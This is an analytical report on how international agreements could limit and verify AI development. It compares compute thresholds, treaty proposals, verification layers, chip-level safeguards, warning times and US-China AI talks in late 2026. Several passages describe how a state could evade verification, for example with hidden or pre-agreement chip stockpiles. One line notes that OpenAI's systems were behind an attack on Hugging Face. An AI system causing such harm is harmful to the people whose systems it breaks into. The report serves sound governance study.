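AI chips fit the theory awkwardly because inspectors can recognise and count them, but the same chip can train a forbidden model or run a bank's customer service chatbot. An agreement can avoid part of this difficulty by requiring every large group of AI chips to be in a declared data centre. A group found anywhere else would then be a violation whatever it was doing, and inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. Missiles became easier to limit once they had their own kind of launch site, and a rule about location could similarly make chips easier to limit.

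The earlier difficulty recurs inside a declared data centre. The theory is pessimistic about it because it assumes that close inspection reveals secrets. That assumption becomes weaker if the experimental methods for telling training from other work prove reliable at full scale.

An agreement that limits chips and large training runs has much better prospects than one that limits what models may do or what researchers may study. The same model can help a company repair its software or help an attacker break into it, and switching between the two takes no time. Research is even harder to limit, since a cheaper way to train models is useful to everyone and needn't involve distinctive equipment. States can sign agreements in such fields, as they did when they banned biological weapons without any system of inspection, but the Soviet Union then built Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons program.

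### What the proposals would limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling or verifying AI development, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table converts their limits on processing speed into H100e.

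| Proposal | Forbids training above | Licenses or monitors training from | Rule on the size of a cluster | By training size, would have allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring from 16 H100s | Neither Kimi K2.5 nor GPT-5 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | Kimi K2.5 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence from 100 H100e, ban above 10,000 | Kimi K2.5, and GPT-5 with a licence |
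| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence from 1,000 H100e, ban above 100,000 | Kimi K2.5, and GPT-5 with a licence |

The highest compute limit is a thousand times the lowest. Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so no known run would have exceeded the limits on total training compute in the two looser proposals. Their cluster limits are stricter, and the original Colossus, with 200,000 chips, would have exceeded both.

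A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP on training compute is far below what Grok 4 used. But it would have prevented models of Grok 4's quality for only a matter of months, until Kimi K2.5 reached that quality with less compute than the limit allows.

Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. This limit matters for catch-up because a developer that downloads a finished model can try to make it more dangerous without doing any of the original training.

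### How the proposals would check

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has the strictest inspection rules. It is the only one of the eight proposals that would gather chips into monitored facilities. It would cap chip production and monitor where AI researchers work. Owners would have to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would check that it stayed off.

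Two of the other proposals leave the limit to negotiators and focus on how to verify compliance. One is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Ben Harack and colleagues. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it covers inspectors and cameras inside data centres, devices on and around the chips, factory inspections, a chip registry, satellite images, protection for whistleblowers, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model.

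The other, a study by Baker and colleagues, covers a broader range of rules than a ban on large training runs. An agreement might, for instance, require developers to test how much a new model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unacceptable risk before releasing it widely. To check a rule like this, inspectors need to know which model, data and code the operator really used, that the declared data centres did no other work, and that the operator has no other data centres.

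Their six layers of verification would supply this evidence in different ways:

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records that the chip keeps of its own work | Insecure older chips may need replacing, and a state may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
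| Sensors | Measurements such as power use, compared with reruns of declared work | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations privately | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence work | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

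Each layer, if fully built, is meant to be enough by itself, so that the others still work if one fails. But the layers are not all independent, because hiding a whole site defeats both taps and sensors, since nobody can attach either to undeclared chips.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three equipment layers until researchers solve many technical problems. They also point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Even if inspectors proved that a model used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, the model could still be dangerous.

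AI 2040's *Plan A* would instead require the parties to publish their AI research. Dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders and then improve their systems slowly together. In the theory's terms, this would remove much of the fear of inspection, because an inspector can't steal what is already public. It would also be a large concession for whichever country is ahead. As a further safeguard, *Plan A* proposes “mutually assured compute destruction”, in which each side could destroy the other's AI hardware.

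Koopmanschap and Barten found that most proposals focus on declared chips and give less attention to keeping new chips under control and finding those already hidden. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include none of the methods for finding hidden hardware that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

### Why a lower limit means closer inspection

How AI fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory depends largely on the cluster size at which an agreement's rules start to apply. Few organisations own 100,000 H100e at one site, and such sites look unlike almost anything else from above, so a rule that starts at that size resembles the limits on missiles. If the rule instead starts at 16 H100s, it covers hardware that many universities, hospitals and banks could own. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts and would cost around $480,000 at the prices Chinese universities paid for restricted Nvidia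 chips.

Neither satellites nor electricity companies can detect a cluster of 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 100 kilowatts, six times what such a cluster needs. To enforce a rule covering clusters this small, governments would need sales records, declarations and the right to enter a great many ordinary buildings, including laboratories with military or commercial secrets. States have usually refused inspections of this kind.

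The rule starts this low because a higher threshold would let some developers avoid inspection. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, and could put 10²³ FLOP into improving an existing model in about six months. They would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one such cluster can't realistically break the main ban. Several hundred such clusters linked together could, and if the rule started at 10,000 H100e, inspectors would have no right to look at any of them.

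| Rule starts at | What it mainly covers | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Race to scale and very large hidden programmes | Satellites, and access to a limited number of sites |
| 10,000 H100e | Also medium-sized developers and hidden programmes | The same, with good chip records |
| 1,000 H100e | Also many developers that are catching up | Chip records and access to thousands of sites |
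| 16 H100s | Nearly all serious training | A register of almost every AI chip, and entry to ordinary workplaces |

Even the lowest of these thresholds would let people run powerful models unmonitored. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold one of the largest open-weight models, so someone could download it and run it on a cluster too small for Scher and colleagues' treaty to monitor. Once a developer has published a model, governments could not tolerably enforce a hardware limit strict enough to stop people from using it. An agreement that aims to prevent such use has to restrict publication.

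### Chips made before the agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can follow every new chip from the factory, the search for hidden hardware has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. But that search has to find chips that nobody was tracking when they were sold, and some have changed hands since.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how new chips could make compliance much easier to verify. It proposes putting a security processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could give outsiders proof of what the AI chip had done, or stop it from breaking certain rules. Two rival blocs that didn't trust each other's designs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the two gave conflicting results.

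They would also have inspectors take apart and image a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had compromised a batch of 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

For a batch of 100 it would be only about 10 per cent. Sampling works fairly well against a secret cluster, which would need many compromised devices, but a thief might need only one compromised device to get a model out of the system.

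Chips already in use have none of these features. Baker and colleagues say that operators could fit taps and sensors to some of them, but only if their owners have declared them. Aarne and Petrie say that a state could get around the whole scheme by legally stockpiling ordinary chips before the agreement and later training forbidden models on them. They think small amounts of unregistered hardware would probably not matter, because the most powerful models need so much more. That is reasonable as long as those models are the main danger, but less convincing for dangerous abilities that a small developer can copy.

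As the world's stock of chips grows and methods become more efficient, a hidden stock becomes less useful for dominating other countries but more useful for reaching any fixed level of danger. If about a million H100e stayed untraced and the world's stock kept tripling each year, their share of it would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent in two years. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could then do what would have taken nine million at the start.

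### Which measures catch which routes

The table below assumes that an agreement is in force, that the necessary tools exist, and that a state is trying to cheat. “Delays” means that a measure slows a violation or reveals it late. The ratings are judgements, and the ones for workload checks depend on methods that researchers have tested on at most eight chips.

| Route | Chip tracking | Site detection | Workload checks | Access to internal models | Human sources |
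|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race to scale** | Catches growth beyond agreed levels | Catches, often before a site opens | Catches long forbidden runs at declared sites | Catches, if testers know what to look for | Catches, but adds little |
| **Undisclosed capability** | Misses, because the chips are already declared | Misses | Delays by limiting training, but misses what a model can do | Catches, perhaps months late | Catches some, because many staff know |
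| **Hidden programme** | Delays by cutting off new chips; misses old ones | Catches large sites; misses small or well-hidden ones | Misses | Misses | Catches some, perhaps after years |
| **Catch-up** | Delays training; misses downloads and theft | Misses most | Catches only work at declared sites | Misses the follower, but can warn what will soon spread | Catches some thefts |

Human sources have some chance of detecting dangerous capabilities on every route, but governments can't predict when a source will provide useful information. The other measures have specific gaps. For example, an agreement that relied on chip tracking and satellites would work well against a race to scale but would miss an undisclosed capability altogether. Only people who have access to unreleased models, or who have a source with that access, could reliably find such a capability.

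That access is also the hardest to get. Anthropic and OpenAI argued with independent evaluators from their own country about what the evaluators could publish. They would be far more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors, and Chinese developers would feel the same about American ones. An agreement might start with a weaker arrangement in which each government tests its own companies' internal models and tells the other the results. A government could lie about the results, but a whistleblower could then expose the lie.

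The measures also affect each other. If chip tracking works well, a cheating state has more reason to use declared data centres, so workload checks have to improve. If both work, stealing a model becomes more attractive, and the agreement then depends on how well the leading developers protect their weights.

### Warning time

Discovering a violation is useful only if there is still time to do something about it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough uranium for a bomb, and inspectors visited its plants often enough to notice long before that. For AI, the equivalent calculation depends on the limit and on the hardware at the site. These are the times needed to reach three limits with chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed:

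| Hardware | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1 million H100e | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cheating developer would need longer than the shortest of these times, because it can't use a million chips efficiently on such a small job. Even so, a large declared data centre could pass a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP between daily inspections. A low limit is still useful at such a site as a tripwire, because a developer would cross it some way before reaching a dangerous capability; companies had trained many models above 10²⁴ FLOP by 2026.

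Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP, a state starts training towards it on 100,000 H100e at a declared site, and inspectors need 30 days to confirm what the run is. The run would take about 290 days, so if it broke the agreement's limit near the start, about 260 days would remain for a response. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, the same run would be legal until it reached the capability. A low limit therefore gives more warning time, which is a better reason to set one than the idea that models just above the limit are dangerous.

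The time gained shrinks as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute requirement threefold a year, the same capability needs 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later, and the run takes 32 days. If inspectors still need 30 days to reach a conclusion, governments have two days to respond. Nobody knows the compute requirement for any dangerous capability, so negotiators would have to guess how much margin to leave and revise the guess regularly.

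Governments have thought less about how to respond to a violation than about how to detect one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response out of their analysis and rely on shutting a facility down as the last resort. This is quick if the owner cooperates, but in a breakout, the state that owns the facility also controls whether it shuts down and can refuse to let inspectors stay. Baker and colleagues suggest treating such a refusal as a violation in itself, as nuclear agreements can do. The other parties would then know immediately that something was wrong, but the case of Iran shows that this doesn't guarantee an effective response.

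Chips could also respond automatically. In some designs, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, which an outside authority has to renew. If licences lasted 30 days, a state that expelled inspectors from the site with 100,000 H100e could complete at most about a tenth of the 10²⁷ FLOP run before its chips stopped. Older chips without this mechanism would keep working. States have good reason to distrust a mechanism that lets foreigners turn off their computers, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licence system could let one bloc restrict another's chips. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement, which protects against abuse. But this is slower, and may fail if the accused state is one of those parties.

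Warning time on the other routes doesn't depend on this arithmetic. If a developer doesn't disclose a capability, outsiders may not hear of the forbidden model until it already exists. If a hidden programme needs a decade to gain a decisive advantage, as the AI 2040 model suggests, even slow human sources might reveal it before then, though perhaps not before it had developed serious cyber weapons. For catch-up, the warning period starts when a leading developer first shows that a capability is possible. For cyberattack, that period has recently lasted four to seven months.

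### US-China talks in late 2026

Nothing that the United States and China have announced so far limits compute, counts chips or admits inspectors. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese one, names the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's statement has almost the same content but names them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump prefers “super intelligence” as a term for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about systems beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

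Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of US-China talks on AI in September. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round was confirmed for 27 November. The two governments were preparing it through their existing trade talks, but it is unclear whether it took place.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods reveals much less than sharing results, and even less than giving access to a model. It is a sensible place to begin, because the two countries could hardly agree on a rule about dangerous capabilities without first agreeing on how to measure them.

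The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. They would likely use the channel when an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other. This could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel would do little about a deliberate violation, and nothing about an incident that the developer hadn't yet traced to its own systems. OpenAI, for example, didn't at first know that its systems were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

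Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control. A promise of this kind belongs to the worst group for arms control in Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an inspector would have to read secret military software to tell them apart.

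Chips would be the easiest thing to limit, but the US and China are in conflict over them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, which affects Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. China objected. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If China catches up, inspectors could no longer track most of the world's chips from a few factories in allied countries, and would need access to Chinese factories as well.

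American officials disagree about how far to cooperate. Trump has said he opposes “any form of globalist regulation” of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the modest results of the September summit might already be near the most that the United States and China could agree to, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

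But contacts between the two armed forces have grown. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that a second group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. A memorandum on preventing military accidents was progressing slowly, partly because views differed within the American government. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce.
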